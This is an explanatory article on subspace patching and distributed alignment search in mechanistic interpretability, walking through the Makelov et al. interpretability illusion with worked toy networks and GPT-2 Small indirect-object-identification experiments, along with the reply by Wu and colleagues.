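# Interpretability illusions from subspace patching: when a found subspace does not mean the model uses it

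## What is subspace patching, and what is it used to show?

Subspace patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs. A researcher runs a language model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. If the output changes as though one concept in the input had changed, such as the city where a landmark stands, the researcher usually concludes that the model represents that concept in the copied part. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether that conclusion is justified.

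Subspace patching is attractive because a model's outputs alone often fit several explanations. If a model writes "he" about a technician whom the text has called "they", the cause could be a stereotype about technicians or a tendency to repeat the most recent pronoun. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used subspace patching to look for these mechanisms in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models.

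### Activations, and the parts of them that a layer ignores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes lists of numbers for each token at each layer. The list at one place in the network, for one input, is an *activation*. The place, specified by layer, token position and component, is a *site*. An activation with d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the whole list, which we can write as a vector v of length 1. The dot product v·act measures how far the activation act extends along that direction.

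Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of layers that communicate through a *residual stream*. Each token has its own stream, a running sum to which every layer adds a result computed from the current total. Two kinds of component add to the stream. *Attention heads* move information from one token's stream to another's, and an *MLP layer* works on one token at a time. The MLP layer expands the stream's contents into a longer list of neurons, typically four times as long, and applies a non-linear function to each. It then multiplies the list by a *down-projection matrix*, which shrinks it back to the width of the stream. Each neuron therefore adds its activation times a fixed vector, its column of that matrix, to the stream.

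Shrinking a list of numbers loses information, and it matters which information is lost. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turns three numbers (a, b, c) into two, (a + b, c), so the activation (3, 1, 2) becomes (4, 2). Adding five times (1, −1, 0) to the activation gives (8, −4, 2), but the output is still (4, 2), because the first two numbers affect it only through their sum, which is still 4. The direction (1, −1, 0) spans the *null space* of W, the set of all vectors v for which Wv = 0. The vectors at right angles to it, which are the combinations of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), make up the *row space*, and any movement within the row space changes the output. Every activation is the sum of a row-space part and a null-space part, which for (3, 1, 2) are (2, 2, 2) and (1, −1, 0).

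In a real MLP layer, the down-projection has a large null space. Each MLP layer in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and the down-projection maps their activations to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that the null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The activations can vary within those dimensions from one input to the next without changing the layer's output.

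### Patching a whole activation, and then part of one

The older technique, *activation patching*, replaces everything at a site. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask which component is responsible for the answer:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt. This is the *source* input.
2. Store the activation at one site, for example the output of a single attention head.
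3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the *base* input, but put the stored activation in place of the one the model computes at that site.

If the model now answers "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome", then something at that site matters for recalling where landmarks are. This operation is a *full patch*, which many papers call an interchange intervention.

A full patch moves everything in the stored activation at once. This may include the city, but also the country, the kind of building, and whatever else the model has computed about the Eiffel Tower. To claim that a particular part of the activation carries the city, the researcher needs to patch that part and leave the rest unchanged.

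A *subspace patch* does this. Write A for the source and B for the base, and take the simplest case, in which the chosen part is a single direction v. The patched activation is

act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

Patching along a direction v takes the difference between the source and base activations' components along v, and moves the base activation along v by that amount. For example, take two neurons, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (2, 1) and a source activation of (1, 8). The component along v is 2 for the base and 7 for the source, so the patch adds 5 times (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), to the base activation, giving (5, 5). The patched activation's component along v is now 7, the same as the source's, and its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is still 1, the same as the base's. Both neurons changed, even though the experiment swapped only one direction, and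 neither prompt produced the activation (5, 5).

For a larger subspace, choose k perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The patched activation becomes

act_B + V Vᵀ (act_A − act_B)

which is the one-dimensional push carried out along all k directions at once. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the operation in an equivalent way: transform the activation into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and transform back. The formula also covers the two familiar extremes. If V holds a single direction that lines up with one neuron, the patch swaps that neuron. If k equals d, nothing of the base activation survives and we are back to a full patch.

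### Why directions, and not just neurons?

Swapping neurons would be much simpler, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how that can go wrong, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). Its two hidden neurons hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero.

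Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Their hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron held p, copying its value from source to base should change the answer to "true", since both inputs would now count as true. But the copied value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead replaces the base reading of 0 with the source reading of 1. The activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum becomes 0.08, and the network answers "true". The network does hold p separately from q, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

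The general version of this idea is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or small subspaces that need not line up with neurons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which this is approximately true of some concepts, from a strong version, in which it is true of all or nearly all concepts. Subspace patching only requires the weak version to hold for the concept under study.

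Researchers moved away from neurons largely because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, but recent work has weakened this argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in a Qwen model have one dominant role. These results concern MLP neurons, not the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore still have to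 look for directions to find a concept in the stream.

### How distributed alignment search finds a subspace

We can find the right angle by hand in two dimensions, but not in 768. Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains neural networks.

DAS starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. In one task, the network receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural hypothesis is that the network works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two answers. "Left pair matches" is an intermediate variable in this hypothesised algorithm, and DAS looks for a subspace that plays its role.

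The test uses pairs of inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), where only the left pair matches, and the source is (D, E, F, F), where only the right pair matches. The correct output for both is "false". If the algorithm runs on the base but "left pair matches" takes its value from the source, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and outputs "true". This is the *counterfactual label*, the output that the network should give after the patch if the hypothesis is right. Because the network normally outputs "false" on both inputs, a patch that left the base unchanged or copied over the whole source would not produce this label.

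The search itself adjusts a rotation of the activation space. The first k coordinates after the rotation are the candidate subspace. DAS swaps them from source to base, rotates back, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the output with the counterfactual label. In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly simplified, it minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, ĥ)

where N is the number of pairs, x is the base input, ĥ the patched activation, c the counterfactual label, and p the probability that the network gives to that label. Gradient descent changes only the rotation. The network's own weights stay frozen, so the network can't learn the algorithm during the search. The rotation, however, does learn, and the only thing the loss measures is the output after the patch. Nothing in it refers to how the network arrives at an answer when nobody intervenes.

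The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patched runs whose output matches the counterfactual label. On the pairs task, DAS scored 1.00 in the first layer on its training pairs, with 16 hidden neurons and eight dimensions of the rotated space assigned to each of the two equality variables. The best group of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60. DAS did not succeed with every hypothesis. When Geiger and colleagues tried an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near chance (0.50) in every layer.

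Their other experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace with perfect accuracy for the variable "the first word entails the second". A further rotation then split that subspace into one part for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of about 0.98. So the subspace encoded the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, even though it had scored perfectly as a representation of entailment.

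Later, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the method easier to apply to large models by introducing Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Trinley and colleagues used this version on pronouns. Other studies replace the rotation with a more flexible transformation. Whatever transformation the search learns is called an *alignment map*.

### From a successful patch to a claim about the model

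One simpler way to test a direction v is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. If a probe succeeds along v, then activations vary along v with the concept, but later parts of the network may not respond to v. For example, a probe on MLP neurons could succeed using only activity in the null space of the down-projection, which has no effect on the layer's output.

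*Steering* adds some multiple of the direction v to an activation while the model runs. If the output changes as intended, moving activations along v can control it. But the experimenter chose how far to move the activation, and the model may never move its own activations along v when the concept changes. Researchers often treat directions found by methods like this as the concept itself. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes this interpretation for concepts such as correctness and safety in question answering, and proposes that the directions reflect the model's own distribution over possible answers.

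A subspace patch seems to close both gaps. It changes the activation along v by v·act_A − v·act_B, which comes from the model's own activations on the two inputs. If those activations did not differ along v, the change would be roughly zero and the output would stay the same. If nothing downstream responded to v, a change of any size would have no effect. A patch that works therefore shows that v has the two properties Makelov and colleagues list as necessary: the two prompts activate it differently, and changing it can change the output.

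From this, it is easy to conclude that the model writes the concept along v at this site and that later layers read it from there. The linear representation hypothesis makes this inference seem natural, because it holds that a single direction serves both to detect a concept and to manipulate it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same inference at the core of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. Under that theory, a model counts as implementing an algorithm if an intervention changes the model's behaviour in the way the algorithm predicts. Researchers still reason this way. For example, Trinley and colleagues write that a high score "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". Their best accuracies ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on the model and the mechanism.

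That claim is about what the model does without intervention, but the evidence comes from runs in which the experimenter moved the activation along v, even if the size of the move came from the model. If v varies with the concept, and moving the activation along v changes the output, does it follow that the model itself uses v to carry the concept?

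## How can patching a direction the model does not use change its output?

Patching a direction v can change the output even if the model does not use v, because v can be the sum of a *causally disconnected* direction and a *dormant* one. Makelov and colleagues described this mechanism in November 2023. Activations along a causally disconnected direction may differ between inputs, but changing them does not affect the output. Activations along a dormant direction barely differ on normal inputs, but changing them would affect the output. Patching v applies part of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which changes the output.

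### The patched output, step by step

Take the hidden activations of an MLP layer with down-projection W, and two perpendicular directions of length 1, v_disc and v_dorm. Suppose that:

- W v_disc = 0, so the layer's output ignores v_disc;
- the source and base activations differ along v_disc by δ = v_disc·act_A − v_disc·act_B, which is not zero;
- the source and base activations have the same component along v_dorm;
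- W v_dorm is a vector that pushes the model towards the source input's answer.

Now patch along v = (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2. The dormant part contributes nothing to the difference between the two inputs, so

v·act_A − v·act_B = δ/√2

The patch adds this amount times v to the base activation:

patched activation = act_B + (δ/√2) v = act_B + (δ/2) v_disc + (δ/2) v_dorm

The two inputs did not differ along v_dorm at all, but the patch has moved the activation along it by δ/2. Multiplying by W removes the v_disc term and leaves

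layer output = W act_B + (δ/2) W v_dorm

The last term steers the model towards the source's answer, and it comes entirely from the intervention.

Patching either direction alone would not change the output. A patch along v_disc adds δ v_disc, which W maps to zero. A patch along v_dorm adds nothing, because the inputs have the same component along it. More surprisingly, patching both directions together, as a two-dimensional subspace, also has no effect, because it moves the activation by δ along v_disc and by zero along v_dorm. Patching a direction can therefore have a large effect even when patching a larger subspace that contains it has none.

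The direction at right angles to v in the same plane is v′ = (v_disc − v_dorm)/√2. When the input changes from base to source, the components along v and v′ both change by δ/√2, so the difference between them, which determines the dormant component, stays the same. Patching v alone changes only the component along v, which creates a difference that the model never produces on its own.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues on similar grounds that its method is less prone to this problem. Unlike DAS, the method searches for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, and v and v′ are strongly dependent.

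### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a network that we can check by hand. It takes a number x and multiplies it by the input weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden units (x, 0, x). It then combines these using the output weights (0, 2, 1):

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input x to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second unit has an output weight of 2, but its activation is always zero, so it is dormant.

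Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. A patch that transfers x should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source. The difference, 4/√2, times the direction gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries x, still holds the base value of 1, and the other 4 comes from the second unit, which is zero on every input without patching.

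This holds for any inputs, not only 1 and 5. For a base x and source x′, the hidden units after the patch are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. Patching the third unit also gives x′. The direction would therefore reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and testing on new inputs would not distinguish it from the third unit.

The hidden units do show a difference. On any input, the second unit is zero and the other two are equal, so the network never produces (3, 2, 1) by itself. Grant and colleagues point out that moving along a dormant direction always creates a *divergent representation*, an activation outside the range that the model produces naturally.

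The exact match with x′ depends on the output weight being 2, because the patch moves the second unit by only half the difference between the inputs. With a weight of 1 the output would be 3, and with a weight of 3 it would be 7. Patching can also raise the output above 5. A formula that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) derive in *Whose Effect Is It?* implies that some direction in this same network changes the output by about 8.3, roughly twice as much as a full patch.

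The units' roles also depend partly on which coordinates we choose. Makelov and colleagues note that if we rotate the hidden layer's coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 can play the role of the third unit.

### Formal definitions

Write M(x) for the model's output on input x, and let U be a subspace of the activations at one site. M with U ← u is the same model after an experimenter sets the part of the activation that lies in U to the value u and leaves the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues then define the two kinds of subspace as follows:

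- U is *causally disconnected* if the output with U ← u equals M(x) for every value u in U.
- U is *dormant* if the output stays approximately equal to M(x), with high probability, when u comes from another input in the data, but some other value of u changes the output substantially.

Whether a subspace is disconnected depends on the model's computation. For an MLP layer, we can tell from the weights, because the whole null space of the down-projection is disconnected. Whether a subspace is dormant also depends on the data. A direction that is dormant on sentences about two people in a shop might vary a lot on computer code. Dormancy is also a matter of degree, so in a real model, patching along a dormant direction may have a weak effect instead of none.

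A disconnected subspace can produce the artefact only if activations vary within it in a way that tracks the concept under study, which the definition of a disconnected subspace does not require. However, the direction that supplies the variation need not be entirely disconnected. *Parasite Features* (2026) generalises the mechanism to any direction that separates the inputs and is causally independent of the direction that steers the output. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject could supply the variation for a patch that changes its verb from singular to plural.

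### Why equal parts give the strongest effect

So far, v has contained equal amounts of the two directions. To see what happens with other mixtures, let α be the angle between v and the disconnected direction:

v = cos α · v_disc + sin α · v_dorm

The inputs differ along v by δ cos α, since only the disconnected part varies. The patch moves the activation along v by that amount, and a fraction sin α of this movement is along v_dorm. The movement along the dormant direction is therefore

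δ cos α sin α = (δ/2) sin 2α

The movement is largest when α is 45 degrees, which gives the δ/2 found above. A smaller angle makes the patch pick up more of the difference between the inputs but apply less of it along the direction that affects the output, and a larger angle does the opposite. The peak is fairly flat, and at 30 degrees the movement is still 87% of the maximum.

Makelov and colleagues prove this for the average over many pairs of prompts, with δ replaced by its mean. Activations along the disconnected direction must therefore differ consistently between the two groups of prompts, or the pushes cancel out on average. The proof also assumes that the dormant component is exactly constant.

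Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two dimensions. Changing the input moves the activation by (1, 0), but the output responds only to movement along (0, 1). Patching the whole activation therefore has no effect, but patching along the line halfway between the two directions moves the activation by (1/2, 1/2), which changes the output by 1/2.

Researchers can check the lemma's prediction that an artefact of this kind, if DAS finds one in an MLP layer, should lie about half in the null space of the down-projection and half in its row space. That mixture scores highest on the objective DAS optimises.

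### Larger subspaces are not immune

A subspace with more dimensions can have the same problem. Suppose we start with the artefact v and add 99 perpendicular directions along which the source and base do not differ. The patch adds V Vᵀ (act_A − act_B), and the 99 new directions contribute nothing to it, so the result is the same as patching v alone. A large activation space is likely to contain many directions along which activations barely vary with a given concept, so where there is a one-dimensional artefact, there are probably higher-dimensional ones too.

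Adding v′ would remove the effect, since the subspace would then contain both v_disc and v_dorm in full. But a search that selects subspaces for changing the output does not favor adding it.

Makelov and colleagues tested this with a 100-dimensional subspace that DAS found in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Patching it reduced the model's log odds for the correct name over the other candidate name by 62% on average. They then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 parts as separate directions. The new subspace contained the old one, but patching it reduced the log odds by only 17%.

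### Removing the null-space part

The same split gives a test for a single direction. Write v = v_null + v_row, where v_null is the part of v in the null space of W and v_row is the part in the row space. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, write out what a patch along v does to the layer's output. With Δ = act_A − act_B, the change is

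(v_null·Δ) W v_row + (v_row·Δ) W v_row

Both terms move the output along W v_row, but the size of the first depends on how the inputs differ along v_null, which W ignores. Makelov and colleagues propose removing v_null and patching again along v_row alone. If the effect disappears or becomes much smaller, the original patch relied on the difference along v_null, which is evidence of an artefact. An effect that stays about the same is evidence against one. They also propose comparing how widely the inputs spread along each part. In an artefact, the inputs should differ clearly along v_null and hardly at all along v_row.

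To apply the test to the three-unit network, we treat the first two units as a layer and the third as a route around it, like the residual stream around an MLP layer. The layer has output weights (0, 2), so the first unit spans its null space and the second spans its row space. Removing the null-space part of (1, 1)/√2 leaves only the second unit, which is zero for both inputs, so the patch's effect on the output falls from 4 to 0.

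Suppose instead that the second unit held x/2, so that the layer did pass x on. For inputs 1 and 5, the unit would contribute 1 and 5 to the output. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 would raise its contribution by 6, and patching the second unit alone would raise it by 4. Two thirds of the effect would remain, which is evidence against an artefact, even though the null-space part exaggerated the effect. The test has no fixed threshold, so intermediate results like this one require judgement.

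The result also depends on where one layer ends and the next begins. Wu and colleagues showed that if all three units belong to one layer, even the third unit fails the test. In a transformer, the MLP layer provides a natural boundary, and its weights determine its null space. The 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues therefore hypothesizes that the MLP activations of pretrained transformers contain directions that strongly shift the model's prediction when patched, but lose much of that effect once their null-space part is removed.

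## Does this happen in a real language model?

The illusion occurs in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019. Makelov and colleagues picked a task for which other researchers had already traced most of the model's computation, and ran DAS in an MLP layer that seems to play almost no part in that computation. Patching the direction DAS found cut the model's log odds for the right answer almost in half, but most of that effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part. In the residual stream, DAS found a direction that flipped most of the model's answers when patched and kept about 90% of its effect under a similar test.

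### The task and the circuit behind it

In *indirect object identification*, a model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" and should continue with "Mary". John appears twice and is the subject of the second clause. Mary appears once and is the indirect object, the person who receives the salt. If the sentence starts with "After John and Mary" instead, the right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the second name rather than the first.

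Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. They described a *circuit*, a set of components that carry out the task together, consisting of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They also acknowledged that their explanation still had gaps. In outline, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, detects the repeated one and predicts the other. The experiments on subspace patching involve two of the seven classes:

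- *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for "subject") add a signal to the residual stream at the last token. There are four of them, in layers 7 and 8. The signal mostly concerns position, and its effect is to turn attention away from the first name or away from the second, depending on where the repeated name stands.
- *Name mover heads*, in layers 9, 10 and 11, read this signal from the stream. It directs their attention to the name that appears only once, and they copy that name to the last token as the model's prediction.

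The layers of GPT-2 Small are numbered from 0 to 11, and in each layer the attention heads come before the MLP. The layer 8 MLP therefore comes after all the S-inhibition heads and before any of the name movers. Because it reads from and writes to the residual stream, it receives the position signal and could in principle change it. But the signal can also bypass this MLP, and Wang and colleagues found that the MLP made no significant contribution. If DAS finds a direction for name position here, there is good reason to doubt that the model uses it.

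Name position is also convenient to look for because it has only two values, so a single direction would be enough to represent it.

### Setting up the search

Makelov and colleagues built their sentences from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, using half of each for training and half for testing. They also used two sentence templates for training and a third for testing, so a direction that worked only for particular names or a particular wording would fail the test. On the test sentences, GPT-2 Small predicts the right name about 91% of the time. It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one about 99% of the time, but sometimes another word is more likely than either name. These figures vary with the choice of sentences. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on a different set.

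They ran DAS at the last token, on several hundred pairs of sentences. In half of the pairs, the base and the source contained the same two names. In the other half, all four names were different, which stops DAS from simply copying a name across. Suppose the base is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and in the source the name that appears only once comes second. A successful patch transfers only position, so it should make the model pick the second name in the base, John, even though the correct answer is Mary.

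They ran the search on the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and on the residual stream just after layer 8. For the final test, they patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names in the first clause.

To score a patch, they compared the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it assigns to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name is the log odds between the two. On the test sentences this difference averages about 3.3, which means odds of about 27 to 1 in favor of the right name. The score is the *fractional logit difference decrease*:

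decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before the patch)

A patch that does nothing scores 0%, and one that makes the two names equally likely scores 100%. Above 100%, the wrong name is more likely than the right one. A negative score means the patch raised the odds in favor of the right name. For a sentence with the average difference of 3.3, a score of 50% would bring the difference down to 1.65, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of the right name.

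Makelov and colleagues also report the share of predictions that each patch flips to the wrong name, which is their version of interchange intervention accuracy.

### What the patches did

| Site | What the patch replaces | Logit difference decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer-8 MLP | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Layer-8 MLP | Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
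| Layer-8 MLP | Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the full MLP layer gives it everything it would have computed on the source sentence, including any information about name position. This made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Yet patching along one direction inside the same layer cut the log odds by almost half. The three-unit network showed the same pattern.

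Splitting the direction into its null-space and row-space parts supports the same conclusion. Patching the null-space part alone has no effect, because the down-projection maps it to zero. Patching the row-space part alone has less than a third of the original effect. So most of the 46.7% effect depends on combining the two parts into one direction, although the row-space part is not perfectly dormant.

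The learned direction is also close to the equal mixture of null-space and row-space parts that the theory predicts. In an equal mixture, each part would have a length of about 0.71, and the measured lengths are 0.65 for the null-space part and 0.75 for the row-space part. A random direction would have a null-space part of length about 0.87 and a row-space part of length about 0.5, because three quarters of the dimensions belong to the null space.

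Makelov and colleagues then plotted how the test sentences spread out along each part. The two name orders separate clearly along the null-space part and much less along the row-space part. Wu and colleagues objected that such plots are weak evidence, since activations can track a concept closely without affecting the output. That is true, but the causal claim here rests on the patching results. The plots support a separate claim about correlation, that the row-space part varies little with name order on normal inputs.

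The most direct evidence is the layer's output to the residual stream. Without a patch, this output barely depends on name order along the direction that the name movers read. After a patch along the learned direction, it depends strongly on name order, with the opposite sign. The patch therefore makes the layer send the name movers a position signal that it hardly sends on its own.

### Does it matter that only 4% of predictions flipped?

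Wu and colleagues, whose reply appeared in January 2024, thought that the low accuracy undermined the whole result. GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these sentences right, so a direction that carried name position should flip far more than 4.2% of predictions. In their own study of Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, DAS reached about 85% even on sentences unlike those it was trained on. They took the 4.2% to mean that DAS had found no relevant structure in the MLP layer, and so had not produced an illusion there.

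They also argued that the logit score is misleading. In their example, a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, and a patch lowers this to 0.5025. The model's behavior has barely changed, but the score is about 50%.

The arithmetic is correct. With two possible answers, the log odds fall by half, from 0.02 to 0.01. But the example assumes a model that initially gives both answers almost equal probability, and GPT-2 Small does not do that on this task. For a sentence with the average logit difference of 3.3, a decrease of 46.7% takes the odds from 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Considering only the two names, the probability of the right one falls from 96% to 85%. This is a real shift in the model's confidence, even though the right name is still more likely. The example does point to one weakness in the score. Because the score averages a ratio over many sentences, a few sentences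 with a very small initial difference could strongly affect the average.

Changing one component may have little effect on accuracy because circuits share work among components. Four heads write the position signal, and three heads do most of the reading. Makelov and colleagues note that a component can shift the log odds by about 50% every time and still almost never flip the prediction, while three such components together would flip it reliably.

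I find this reply convincing, and the best evidence for it comes from the other side of the dispute.

 

Wu and colleagues ran DAS separately on each of the 12 attention heads in layer 8, and accuracy was 0% for every one, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Heads 6 and 10 together stayed below 20%, while the combined output of all the heads in the layer reached about 48%. So a component can belong to the circuit and still score zero when DAS searches it alone, which means that an accuracy of 4% doesn't show whether the MLP direction matters.

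A researcher who searched this MLP layer and looked only at accuracy would have moved on. One who looked at log odds, the main measure in the original work on this circuit, would have wrongly concluded that the layer carries a large share of the position signal. Such differences between metrics are common in patching experiments. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that Zhang and Nanda found that results can vary substantially with the choice of metric and method.

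Nobody disputes the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own code and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP. They also searched the MLP layer's output, after the down-projection, and got 0%. The mechanism would explain the difference between 4% and 0%, because the down-projection removes all variation along the null space, leaving DAS none to combine with a dormant direction. But this is weak support, because the gap is only four percentage points.

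### Other explanations for the MLP direction

The MLP layer may represent name position in a larger subspace, of which a single direction captures only part. To test this, Makelov and colleagues separated the null-space and row-space parts of the directions in the 100-dimensional subspace described earlier. The patch then lost most of its effect on the log odds, and the share of flipped predictions fell from 13% to 2%. They did the same with a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, using the query matrix of one name mover head to define the two parts. This made almost no difference, with the logit score going from 190% to 200% and the share of flipped predictions from 89% to 86%. Using more dimensions made both patches stronger, but only the MLP patch depended on keeping the two parts together.

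Another possibility is overfitting. DAS has many parameters to adjust, and with little data it might find a direction that exploits chance patterns in the training sentences. To test this, DAS was trained on sentences with only two names and one template. It did overfit, scoring much higher on its training sentences than on the full test set. But the scores were still highest around layer 8, where the position signal passes, and small elsewhere. Overfitting also can't explain the main result, which was measured on names and wording that were not in the training data.

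The hardest possibility to exclude is that the MLP layer does something for this task that Wang and colleagues missed. Makelov and colleagues addressed it with a control that removes everything the layer learned in training:

1. Draw random weights and biases for a new MLP layer, scaled so that its outputs are about as large as those of the real one.
2. Feed it the same residual stream, but leave the real layer in place, since a random replacement might make the model produce nonsense.
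3. Run DAS on the neurons of the random layer. For each patch, compute how much the random layer's output changes, and add that change to the real layer's output.

DAS found a direction in the random layer that reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the real one.

A random layer can't have learned to represent name position. It can only scramble what the residual stream already contains and write the result back in arbitrary directions, but that is enough for DAS to find a direction that works. So a successful patch in this MLP layer is evidence that the layer sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but very little evidence about what the layer computes. The control shows that we would see a result at least this strong whether or not the real layer used name position, so it doesn't prove that the layer is idle.

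### A direction that the model does use

The residual-stream direction passed an adapted version of the same test. We can compute an MLP layer's null space from its weights, but the residual stream after layer 8 has no null space, because the later attention heads together read all 768 of its dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the three main name mover heads as a stand-in for everything downstream.

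An attention head computes a *query* from the current token and a *key* from each token it could attend to, and their dot products determine how much it attends to each one. Each name mover's query depends on 64 dimensions of the stream, so the three heads together read at most 192. Those 192 dimensions serve as the row space, and the other 576 as the null space. The part of the learned direction inside the row space has 91% of the direction's length, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Removing the null-space part lowered the logit score only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

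This null space is only approximate. Patching the part of the direction inside it still scored 13.9%, presumably because other components read it.

Stronger evidence comes from a second direction, which they found without DAS. They took the difference between the name movers' attention to the two names and computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the stream shifts attention most from one name to the other. They averaged it over many sentences to cancel the effects of particular names and keep the effect of position. A gradient normally describes only very small changes, but the attention scores depend nearly linearly on the stream, so it is a reasonable guide to larger changes too.

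This gradient direction and the DAS direction have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.03 for random directions in 768 dimensions. DAS uses only the model's output and the gradient method uses only the name movers, so their agreement is hard to attribute to chance. Patching along the gradient direction scored 111.5% and flipped 45.1% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues conjecture that the DAS direction works better than the gradient direction because it also influences other heads, such as the "backup" name movers that Wang and colleagues found.

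The name movers read this direction. To find which components write to it, one experiment measured the output of every attention head and MLP layer in the layers leading up to the site along the DAS direction. Only the S-inhibition heads' contributions differed between the two name orders; the layer-8 MLP's did not. This result separates the two learned directions better than any of the patching scores. A patch in the MLP layer works by making the layer write along the residual-stream direction, but in normal operation the layer doesn't write the position signal there.

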